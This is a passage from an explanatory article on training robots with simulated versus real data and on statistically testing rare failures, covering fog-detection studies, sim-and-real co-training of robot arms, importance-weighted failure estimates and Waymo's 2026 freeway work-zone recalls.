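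The two-legged robot that collapsed because its simulator modelled joint friction poorly is some evidence of how faults could affect a real robot. Wear also changes joint friction, so a walking policy that works well on a new robot could fail on a worn one, even on an ordinary floor.

### Detecting objects in fog and rain

The evidence about rare conditions is better for perception models, because a team can test them on recordings of real bad weather without putting anyone at risk.

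Hahner and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, added simulated fog of various densities to 3,469 lidar scenes recorded in clear weather, calculating how the fog would have changed each echo. They trained five detectors with and without the simulated fog, then tested them on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. The table gives average precision for cars, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses cars or reports false ones.

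| Detector | Dense fog, trained on clear weather | Dense fog, trained with simulated fog | Clear weather, trained on clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 47.4 | 77.1 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 48.0 | 76.5 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 44.0 | 75.2 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 39.1 | 74.6 |

Training on simulated fog improved every detector, but it closed only 3% to 13% of the performance gap between dense fog and clear weather. No training could close the whole gap, because dense fog removes some echoes completely.

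For pedestrians, three detectors improved and two got slightly worse. PV-RCNN's score fell from 41.9 to 40.7 after training with simulated fog. A simple filter that kept only the points appearing in both the strongest and the last echo raised it to 43.1 without any new training. The dense-fog scenes contained only 490 pedestrians, so differences of a point or so could be chance. Still, an engineer who looked only at the scores for cars would have expected a benefit for pedestrians that PV-RCNN did not show.

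In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers replaced the fog equations with a video model. A language model rewrote the description of each real driving clip to specify rain, fog, snow or a different time of day. The video model then generated a new clip with the same road layout and vehicles. A vision-language model rejected 3% of the clips for visible faults, and the researchers trained on the rest along with the real clips. The test set was 2,800 other clips, including real rain, fog and night driving.

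A lane detector trained on 2,000 real clips scored 0.458 in real rain and 0.524 in real fog, on a scale from 0 to 1. When each round of training also included an equal number of synthetic clips, it scored 0.506 and 0.572. An ordinary image-editing library that adds rain, fog and darkness to existing pictures achieved about half of this gain, raising the scores to 0.483 and 0.551. The synthetic clips helped less when there was more real data, improving the fog score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% with 20,000.

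The same paper contains the figures for a comparison with real data. The scores below are for detecting vehicles with one camera.

| Training data | Real rain | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real clips | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| 2,000 real clips and synthetic clips | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| 20,000 real clips | 0.432 | 0.418 |
| 20,000 real clips and synthetic clips | 0.468 | 0.442 |

Using ten times as much real driving data raised the fog score by 0.153, while adding synthetic clips raised it by 0.043. The additional real clips came from the same general collection and were not selected for fog. More synthetic data was not always better. With six cameras, adding half as many synthetic clips as real ones raised the fog score from 0.320 to 0.328, but adding an equal number lowered it to 0.317.

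Another experiment in the paper gave a stronger result for synthetic data. Adding 420,000 synthetic clips to 1,000 human-labelled real ones improved the detector about as much as using 9.3 times as many real clips would have. But the video model had generated the synthetic clips from the mapped roads and labelled vehicles in 52,000 other real clips, so the result still depended on a large real dataset.

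Generated lidar data helped less. Adding them to 1,000 real clips raised a lidar detector's score from 0.240 to 0.250, whereas adding another 1,000 real clips raised it to 0.289. These scores are averages over all weather, so they don't show whether generated lidar data help in fog.

A synthetic image can also look convincing and still be poor training data. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added fog to clear-weather images from Waymo's public dataset. In 440 comparisons, people preferred these images to those of an established method 93% of the time. But detectors trained on the synthetic fog and then on real fog, with the usual settings, did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. Mohamed and Huang then increased the learning rate tenfold for the real images, so that each one changed the model more. With this change, the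 synthetic fog improved scores by up to 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one point on the scale Hahner and colleagues used.

For some robots, engineers lack the real recordings needed for such a test. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of how cameras detect drones, reports that the real datasets in that field largely exclude visible bad weather. An engineer who trains a drone detector on synthetic snow therefore has few real recordings of snow to test it on.

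None of these studies tested airborne dust or a vibrating sensor. Their fog results are weak evidence about dust, because fog and dust scatter light differently, and are no evidence about a loose camera mount.

### Robot arms trained on real and simulated data

For robot arms, the usual method is co-training, in which one policy learns from a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. The training program minimises a weighted loss:

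L = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_sim

Here α is the share of real examples in training. Pooling 50 real demonstrations with 950 simulated ones of similar length would give an α of 5%, but an engineer can raise α by sampling the real ones more often.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, compared policies trained only on real data with policies trained on mixtures of real and simulated data. Each policy had 20 trials at pushing a T-shaped block into position with a real arm. With 10 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised the number of successes from 2 to 14. With 50, it raised the number from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy trained only on real data succeeded in all 20 trials, so adding simulation could not raise the success rate. The figures of 14 and 19 probably exaggerate the benefit a little, because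 they are the best results from several mixtures. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture did better than real data alone.

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers six tasks on an arm and a humanoid, with 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each. Adding simulated data raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2%. Closing a cabinet door accounted for 15 of those 38 percentage points. In ten trials of that task, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded once, and the policy trained on both succeeded every time. The average gain on the other five tasks was 27 points.

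Maddukuri and colleagues also tested the robots in conditions missing from their real training data. With unfamiliar objects, adding simulated data raised success from 33% to 50% on the arm and from 10% to 80% on the humanoid. With objects in positions that the real demonstrations had left out, success rose from 11% to 28% on the arm and from 43% to 100% on the humanoid. The simulated data included varied objects and positions, so it filled a known gap. The tests did not include glare, dust, vibration or darkness.

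The best mixture is hard to predict. Maddukuri and colleagues gave the humanoid 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup. It did best when 99% of the training examples were simulated, close to the 98% that pooling all the demonstrations would give, and worse with an even split. Above 99%, success fell from 95% to as little as 60%. Wei and colleagues likewise found that success dropped abruptly as the real share approached zero. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) compares eight ratios, from no real data to only real data. Testing eight ratios with 20 trials each would take 160 trials on a real robot for a single task, and the best ratio for ordinary conditions might not be the best for low sun.

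Researchers also disagree about whether to mix simulated and real data or train on them in sequence. Wei and colleagues got better results from mixing than from training on simulation first. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports the opposite for a mixture that also included recordings of people doing the task. The success rate was 55% when all the data was used together and 75% when the real-robot data came last. The stated margin of error corresponds to about 20 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

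Adding real data to simulated data does not always help. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 53.3% of trials, with 20 trials on each of three tasks. A policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better on the task where the paper compares the two. The paper suggests that remaining visual differences between the real and simulated data may have interfered with learning.

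### A test under red light and on a faster belt

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing rare conditions. Their robot arm picked objects from a moving conveyor belt and sorted them by colour. None of the 100 real demonstrations included red lighting or a fast belt, but about 1,500 simulated ones covered both.

The researchers made several versions of the simulated data. In the matched version, they fitted the simulator's cameras and arm to measurements of the real ones and adapted the simulated movements from human demonstrations. In the unmatched version, they used standard specifications and movements from a planning program. They varied the lighting in both. They trained a small policy from scratch and fine-tuned a larger one already trained on other robots. The table shows successes on the real robot.

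| Policy and training data | Usual conditions | Red light | Faster belt | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 100 real | 16/24 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/9 |
| Small, 100 real and unmatched simulation | 18/24 | 0/8 | 6/8 | 5/9 |
| Small, 100 real and matched simulation | 23/24 | 7/8 | 6/8 | 6/9 |
| Large, 100 real | 14/24 | 8/8 | 2/8 | 4/9 |
| Large, 1,000 real | 24/24 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 3/9 |
| Large, 100 real and matched simulation | 24/24 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 6/9 |

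The red-light results show that a simulator can include a condition and still not prepare a policy for it. The small policy failed all eight trials after unmatched simulation and succeeded in seven after matched simulation, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Matching only the cameras and arm, or only the movements, gave three successes in eight each. The large policy handled red light without simulation, presumably because its earlier training was varied enough.

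More ordinary data helped the policies handle the faster belt, even though none of the real demonstrations included one. Increasing those demonstrations from 100 to 1,000 raised the large policy's successes from two to six out of eight attempts, and those of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 from one to eight. With only 100 demonstrations, both policies still failed often in the usual conditions, so they probably had basic skills left to learn. The same increase would help less for a robot that already works well in those conditions.

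Over all 50 trials, including one that combined every change, the large policy succeeded 41 times when trained on 1,000 real demonstrations and 45 times when trained on 100 real ones plus matched simulation. The difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests the simulated data helped about as much as 900 more ordinary demonstrations. The study covers one task, and Industrial Next, the company where most of the researchers work, supplied the robot and developed the large policy.

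For the yard robot, red light is an imperfect substitute for low sun, because it can change the colours in an image without hiding anyone's outline.

Liu and colleagues also describe a trial in which the robot approached an object as a human operator would, missed it, and then accelerated along the belt to catch up, a movement typical of the simulated data. The real data had few such recoveries because the team had discarded failed attempts. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a policy's actions with its training examples. On the real robot, most actions resembled real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated examples supplied actions where real ones were missing.

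If this pattern holds more widely, a robot relies most on its simulated training when it meets something rare. The simulated low-sun scenes would then have to be more accurate than the ordinary ones, although engineers have fewer real recordings to check them against.

### Contact and soft objects

Lee contrasts walking with hammering a nail. For hammering, a simulator has to calculate all the forces between the hand and the hammer, and a small error can teach the robot a grip that works only in simulation. Lee says nobody can yet simulate ropes, balloons or half-full glasses of wine accurately enough either, and considers the behaviour of people and animals even harder to simulate.

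The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanical causes of this difficulty. One is that objects in contact switch abruptly between sticking and sliding. Suppose a box weighs 20 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5, so the box starts to slide at a push of 10 newtons. A push of 9.5 newtons doesn't move it. If the simulator sets the coefficient 10% too low, at 0.45, the simulated box starts to slide at 9 newtons, and the same 9.5-newton push moves it.

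Another cause is that position and force depend on each other once two surfaces touch. Suppose an arm moves rigidly to each commanded position as it presses a peg against a metal plate, and the contact acts like a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre. If the real plate is a millimetre closer than the simulated one, the arm presses 50 newtons harder than it did in training. A millimetre error in the position of a distant wall would make no difference to a walking robot.

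Wei and colleagues measured the effect of such errors using a second simulator in place of the real robot. Success was 15.5% higher when the training simulator's physics matched the test exactly than when it used a simpler model of pushing. Matching the images exactly made the policy slightly worse. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the two simulators still required different actions because their physics differed, but the images no longer showed which simulator the policy was in.

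Results on real robots fit this explanation but don't prove it. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a dataset for two-armed mobile robots, reports tests with four mixtures of real and simulated data. On two tasks, the policy ACT never succeeded with any mixture, which the paper attributes to difficult contact. But contact alone can't explain the failure, because another policy, Diffusion Policy, reached success rates of 0.8 and 0.5 on the same tasks with the most simulated data.

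Simulators are also improving. Docca, writing for NVIDIA, reports that the company MicroAGI uses NVIDIA's latest simulator to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, a task that involves both contact and a flexible object. Docca gives no success rate for the real arm.

These results concern difficult tasks in ordinary surroundings. A rare condition can make contact harder to simulate, because a wet parcel or a worn gripper pad changes the friction. According to Zhang and colleagues, accurate recordings of contact failures and near-misses are scarce, so engineers have little data for correcting a simulator in such cases.

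### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

Simulation can also help to find failures, which an engineer then confirms on real hardware. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a car that ran Apollo, an open-source driving program. They built a simulated copy of a test track in California and chose a scenario in which the car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The test had five steps:

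1. The program ran 1,294 simulated versions, varying when the pedestrian started to walk, how far they went before stopping and how long they hesitated.
2. It marked a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the runs were unsafe.
3. The researchers chose seven versions, of which two were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were clearly safe.
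4. They repeated these on the track 23 times with the real car and a moving dummy.
5. They replayed the recordings to find out why the car had failed.

Of the eight track runs that repeated an unsafe simulation, five were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 that repeated a safe simulation, 14 were safe. If the researchers had chosen versions at random, with 2% of them unsafe, the 23 runs would have had only about a 37% chance of including an unsafe one. The simulator therefore helped them find real failures quickly.

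Simulation was much less reliable as proof of safety. Of 15 track runs of versions that looked safe in simulation, one was unsafe, so the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as about 28%. In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Repeated track runs of the same version also differed, and in one version the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

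Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, usually because the car alternated between waiting and going. Another came from a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only the collision came from perception, when the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The scenario involved a rare event in ordinary conditions, so the study provides little evidence about whether a simulator can predict a camera's failures in low sun or a lidar's in dust.

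The tests were also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### The dispute over simulated and real data

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder (2026) has "a high degree of confidence" that reinforcement learning for robots will take place in conventional simulators built from real scenes. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Imitation leaves robots unreliable, he argues, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a policy has to learn to recover from its own mistakes.

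World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in its reconstructed scenes transferred directly to several kinds of robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on real hardware and where they would fail. In July 2026, World Labs acquired the company that built the system, so it has a commercial interest in these claims.

The roboticist Sergey Levine argued in 2025 against relying on substitutes for real robot data. Lee's position is narrower, because he accepts that simulation works for walking, running and dancing. But he argues that most economically valuable tasks are more like hammering. For those, companies have to either pay people to record demonstrations or deploy robots that don't yet work well, and both are slow and expensive.

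The co-training results count against a strict version of Lee's view. In experiments by Maddukuri and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, adding simulation data greatly improved how well real robots handled objects. However, most of the tasks involved picking things up and putting them down, which requires far less accurate contact forces than hammering. The policies also learned from real demonstrations, so the results support adding simulation to real data more than replacing real data with it.

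The co-training studies don't settle Vedder's argument either, because they used simulation to produce more demonstrations to imitate, while Vedder proposes letting robots practise in simulation by trial and error. Figure's walking robot was trained that way, but both sides agree that walking is easy to simulate. In *Zero-HLM*, simulation alone beat a mixture of simulated and real data, which gives some support to the view that real demonstrations are not always necessary.

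The best evidence for real data comes from *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, where ten times as much real driving helped far more in fog than synthetic clips did. Wei and colleagues also found, in additional experiments with a simulated stand-in for the real robot, that the benefit of more simulated data levelled off until they added more data from the target environment. Simulated data are still cheap enough to be worth using. A team with 2,000 real clips that can't afford 18,000 more would benefit from generating synthetic clips of fog.

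Lee's remark about people may be the part of the argument that matters most for the yard robot. The robot has to detect someone in front of a low sun and also learn what that person might do next. Someone dazzled by the sun might stop, walk on without seeing the robot, or step backwards. None of the experiments on real robots tested whether a policy had learned this from simulated people.

### Simulation compared with targeted collection

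A fair comparison would train one policy on real recordings of a rare condition and another on simulated ones, then test both in the real condition. Each available study covers only part of this comparison. Majumdar and colleagues showed large gains from about an hour of targeted recording per condition, but did not test simulated data as an alternative. Liu and colleagues compared simulation with more real demonstrations, but those were recorded under ordinary conditions, with no red light or fast belt.

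*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* added real and synthetic clips to the training data of a driving policy that had too few examples of sharp left turns and of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The researchers found 1,000 more real clips of these, kept 400 for testing and used the rest for training. They then generated up to 3,000 synthetic versions in different weather. The synthetic clips made up at most 2% of the training set, but they reduced the error in the predicted path by 11% for clips with vulnerable road users and by 7% for left turns. The error in general driving hardly changed. The policy predicted paths from recorded video and did not steer a car.

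All the policies in that experiment trained on the targeted real clips, so the result shows what synthetic versions add to such recordings, not whether they could replace them. It suggests that the yard robot's owner could sensibly start by recording a few dozen drives into low sun, then use a simulator to vary the people, the parked trailers and the ground in those scenes.

To find out which kind of data helps more, the owner could train three copies of the policy, one with 50 real drives into low sun, one with simulated low-sun drives, and one with 50 more ordinary drives. The robot would then approach a dummy using each copy on the same winter afternoons. The third copy is needed because extra practice can improve a robot even in conditions that the new data don't contain, as happened with the faster belt. Without it, the owner might credit the low-sun recordings with a gain that any 50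 drives would have produced.

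## Testing whether the gap has closed

After adding low-sun recordings or simulated dust to the training data, the yard robot's owner needs to check whether the robot now fails less often in those conditions. Ruling out a rare failure takes many runs, but ordinary operation provides few in rare conditions.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

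(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 100 dusty runs, the owner needs about 300 dusty runs without a failure, because −ln 0.05 is about 3 and 3 / 0.01 = 300. If dust occurs in one drive in a thousand, collecting those runs takes about 300,000 ordinary drives, or more than three years at 250 drives a day.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

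Each failure makes the test longer. The bound becomes about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so the owner would need 470 or 630 dusty runs instead of 300. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs and so not passing the shorter test.

Many of the robot-arm studies use about 20 trials per condition, which leaves a wide range of possible success rates. The 95% interval for the success rate is 68% to 99% after 18 successes in 20 trials, and 27% to 73% after 10. A policy that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a failure rate of 14%.

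These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the robot stays the same. If the 300 dusty runs came from a few sessions and were equivalent to only about 100 independent ones, the bound would be 3% instead of 1%. Retraining restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

### Holding out whole conditions

The owner should hold out whole days of drives, so that the test measures more than how well the policy has memorized its training drives. For example, if there are 60 low-sun drives from 12 days, the 15 drives from three of those days could form the test set.

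Another test is to leave a condition out of training. The engineer trains a policy without any smoke, tests it in smoke, and repeats this for each condition on the list. Suppose a policy trained without dusk succeeds in 90% of runs at dusk, but one trained without low sun succeeds in only 30% of runs into low sun. The owner has good reason to spend the recording budget on low sun. The results also give a rough idea of how the policy would handle a condition that nobody has listed, though probably an optimistic one, since someone had already thought of every condition tested.

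A test set loses its value if engineers use it repeatedly to choose between policies. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 80%, and give each one 50 independent test runs. The best of the 20 would score about 90%, with the extra 10 points due to luck. The owner should therefore set aside some test days that nobody looks at until the final version is ready.

### Staging the condition and reweighting the results

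Staging dust reduces the number of drives needed from 300,000 to 300, but only if the staged dust resembles real dust. Engineers usually stage severe conditions more often than they occur, because severe conditions produce more failures to study. The average failure rate over the staged runs is then higher than the real rate.

Suppose the owner stages 100 runs at each of three dust densities and knows from dust sensors how common each density is in the yard.

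| Dust | Share of staged runs | Share of real dusty drives | Failures in 100 staged runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1/3 | 80% | 0 | 2.4 |
| Moderate | 1/3 | 18% | 1 | 0.54 |
| Dense | 1/3 | 2% | 20 | 0.06 |

The robot failed in 7% of the staged runs. To estimate its failure rate in real dust, the engineer multiplies each failure by an importance weight, which is the probability of that run's conditions in reality divided by their probability in the test:

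estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ 1[run i fails] · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here x_i stands for the conditions in run i, p for their natural probability, q for their probability in the test and n for the number of runs. In the example, the estimate is (1 × 0.54 + 20 × 0.06)/300, or 0.58%.

The estimate depends on how often each dust level occurs in real drives as well as on the failures. If dense dust made up 5% of real dusty drives, with the share of light dust reduced to match, the estimate would be 1.18%.

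The 0.58% estimate is also less certain than it looks. One failure in light dust would raise it to 1.38%, the same increase that 40 failures in dense dust would cause. Zero failures in 100 light-dust runs are consistent with a failure rate of 3% in those conditions, which would add 2.4 percentage points to the total. The owner therefore has too few light-dust runs to claim an overall failure rate below 1%.

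This problem can become severe in a long simulated drive. A simulator that makes pedestrians behave more dangerously has to correct for every change, and the weight of a run is the product of the corrections at all its steps. Suppose each correction is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 at each step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and more than 300 million after 500. A handful of runs with enormous weights then determine the result, so its variance is very high.

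Drawing a tenth of the test runs from the natural distribution p keeps every weight at or below 10, because the test distribution q is then at least a tenth of p everywhere. Changing fewer steps also helps limit the weights.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A search program can repeatedly adjust a simulated scene to bring the robot closer to a collision. This often finds failures quickly, and Fremont and colleagues reproduced many of their simulated failures on a test track. But a search gives no failure rate, because it doesn't measure how often the scenes it finds would occur. A search that finds no failures may also have missed the scenes that cause them.

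Neural bridge sampling combines a search with an estimate of the rate. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. For the yard robot, it might work as follows:

1. The engineer defines a continuous safety score, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, and a value that counts as failure.
2. The program draws ordinary scenes from their natural distribution.
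3. It moves these scenes towards failure in stages, each favouring lower scores than the last, while still taking account of how likely each scene is.
4. It estimates the ratio between each stage and the next. A neural network reshapes the scenes so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate.
5. It multiplies the ratios to get the failure probability.

Six stages, each with a ratio of one in ten, would give a probability of one in a million without the program having to wait for an event that rare at any stage. According to the paper's analysis, the number of runs needed grows with the square of log(1/p), where p is the failure probability, whereas for random sampling it grows with 1/p. If the failure rate fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, random sampling would need a thousand times as many runs and the staged method about four times as many.

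The paper measured the benefit as a smaller error for the same number of simulations, so it gives no single speed-up figure. In one test, the method could distinguish the rare-failure rates of two car-racing programs with similar average scores. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, described in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), was 2 to 20 times as fast as random simulation at evaluating a driving system on a simulated highway.

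Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report far larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to cause a crash. They removed uneventful moments, which make up most of traffic, from the training and joined the critical ones together. This puts into practice the filtering that Liu and Feng analysed in their theorem. The importance weights also stay manageable, because the surrounding cars behave naturally except at a few moments.

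The team tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added to what the car perceived. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in natural traffic would have. The speed-up applies to dangerous behaviour by other drivers, which the program controlled. A similar program for the yard robot would need to control the dust or the sun and have a reliable model of how they affect the sensors. Speeding up the estimate doesn't correct errors in the simulator, so if the simulated dust is too thin, the estimated failure rate will still be wrong.

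### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Real trials can correct a simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both on the real robot and in simulation, with the same objects and starting positions, and then many more in simulation alone. The basic estimate is:

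real success rate ≈ (average over all simulated runs) + (average of real minus simulated results over the pairs)

Suppose the yard robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs into low sun. In 50 paired runs, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in the yard. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimated success rate in the yard is 80%.

The simulator has to succeed and fail in roughly the same runs as the real robot, but it can be wrong on average because the pairs remove its bias. If the correlation between paired results is r, and the simulated runs are practically unlimited, the best version of this estimate has 1 − r² times the variance of an estimate from the real trials alone. For the same precision, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of real trials needed by a quarter, and 0.9 reduces it by about four fifths.

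Badithela and colleagues tested two robot-arm policies and found that the method needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach similar bounds. This saving is useful but far smaller than the speed-ups from simulation alone, because real trials are still needed to correct for the simulator's errors.

The saving helps less with very rare failures. If the simulator and the real robot agree in all 50 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 6% of runs, by the same 3/n rule. Fifty pairs therefore can't confirm a simulated failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The owner could choose pairs from scenes the simulator rates as dangerous and correct for that choice with importance weights, but this would not target dangers missing from the simulator.

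### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience shows how hard it is to confirm a repair, even with thousands of robotaxis. In June 2026, the company recalled the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The amended filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes events up to the end of June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) continue the account by describing a later filing.

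| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter work zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs the recall software |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
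| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The June filing gives two causes, which could occur together. The cars failed to recognise a work zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. In its first version, dated 17 June, NHTSA has only a general description of the remedy. The amended version of 2 July lists the changes:

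- better recognition of freeway work zones
- a more appropriate priority for work zones over other freeway hazards
- lower speed when a car detects that it may be in a work zone
- a better response to emergency vehicles in the same situation
- operational changes to identify planned work zones in advance and to let remote staff give more help to a car that enters one

The remedy therefore changed perception, planning and operations. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. However, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a local report, dates the resumption to late July.

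The filing does not give the number of work zones the cars handled correctly, or any test results for the new software. Without the number of work zones, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 13 entries, which could be 13 in 200 or 13 in 20,000. The 11 entries in October and November show that the problem remained after the June remedy, but for the same reason they don't show whether the remedy helped. If the cars met three times as many closures as before the remedy, their failure rate fell by more than 70%.

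The entries were also unlikely to be independent. Five came on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, so several cars may have encountered the same closure. The 13 entries may therefore provide little more evidence about different kinds of work zone than three independent ones would.

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix ignored signs at closed ramps. Waymo changed its operations, but in May its cars in the Bay Area passed between cones from the next lane. The change in location resembles a held-out condition. A test that replayed only the Phoenix events could have shown that the April problem was gone without revealing the one in May. It would be better to repair the software using closures from some cities and test it on closures from others, including different arrangements of cones, signs and lights.

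Rivers reports that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. If these are two separate events, the later one followed the 6 November update and is direct evidence that the update was insufficient. If they are the same event and the earlier date is right, it preceded the update and cannot show whether the update worked.

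In another incident, police cars were slowing traffic on Highway 280 when a Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a work zone, but moving roadblocks also occur outside work zones. A fix for two conditions together may not cover either one alone.

According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when it filed the November recall. In the meantime it has stopped freeway driving in all its markets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles before they return. As a rough guide, the 3/n rule implies that Waymo would need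 about 3,000 independent closures without an entry, on a test track, in simulation or with a safety driver, to show that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000.

School buses have posed a similar problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had received new software by the time of the report. Claims Journal reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations under investigation came after the software update. The update therefore did not end the violations, but the higher count afterwards doesn't by itself show that it made things worse, since the fleet may have met many more buses in that period.

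### What an average shows about one condition

Waymo also has strong evidence of good overall performance. The company says its driverless cars had covered about 271 million miles in five areas through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and 1,026 for human drivers. Chance alone would change a rate based on 185 crashes by only about 15% either way, so it can't explain the difference.

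An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

Waymo's vehicles can have a low crash rate and still enter work zones, because the rate doesn't count entries that cause no crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so they added nothing to its count of injury crashes. According to Waymo, the reduction in injury crashes was 82% as of March 2026, over 220 million miles. All 13 entries into work zones came in the following quarter, and the reduction at the end of June was still 82%.

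Even a much higher crash rate in work zones could barely change the average. Suppose closed freeway lanes made up one mile in 100,000, or about 2,700 miles of the total, and cars in them had injury crashes at 100 times their usual rate. We would expect about 0.2 extra crashes, compared with 185 overall.

The comparison may also cover freeways poorly. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets. If the June edition does the same, the 82% is mainly evidence about surface streets, where Waymo still operates.

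Breaking down an average can reveal such differences. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that, of the four cities in the insurance institute's study, only in Austin was Waymo's crash rate higher than that of human drivers. A passenger there would have learned little about local risk from the 68% reduction across all four cities.

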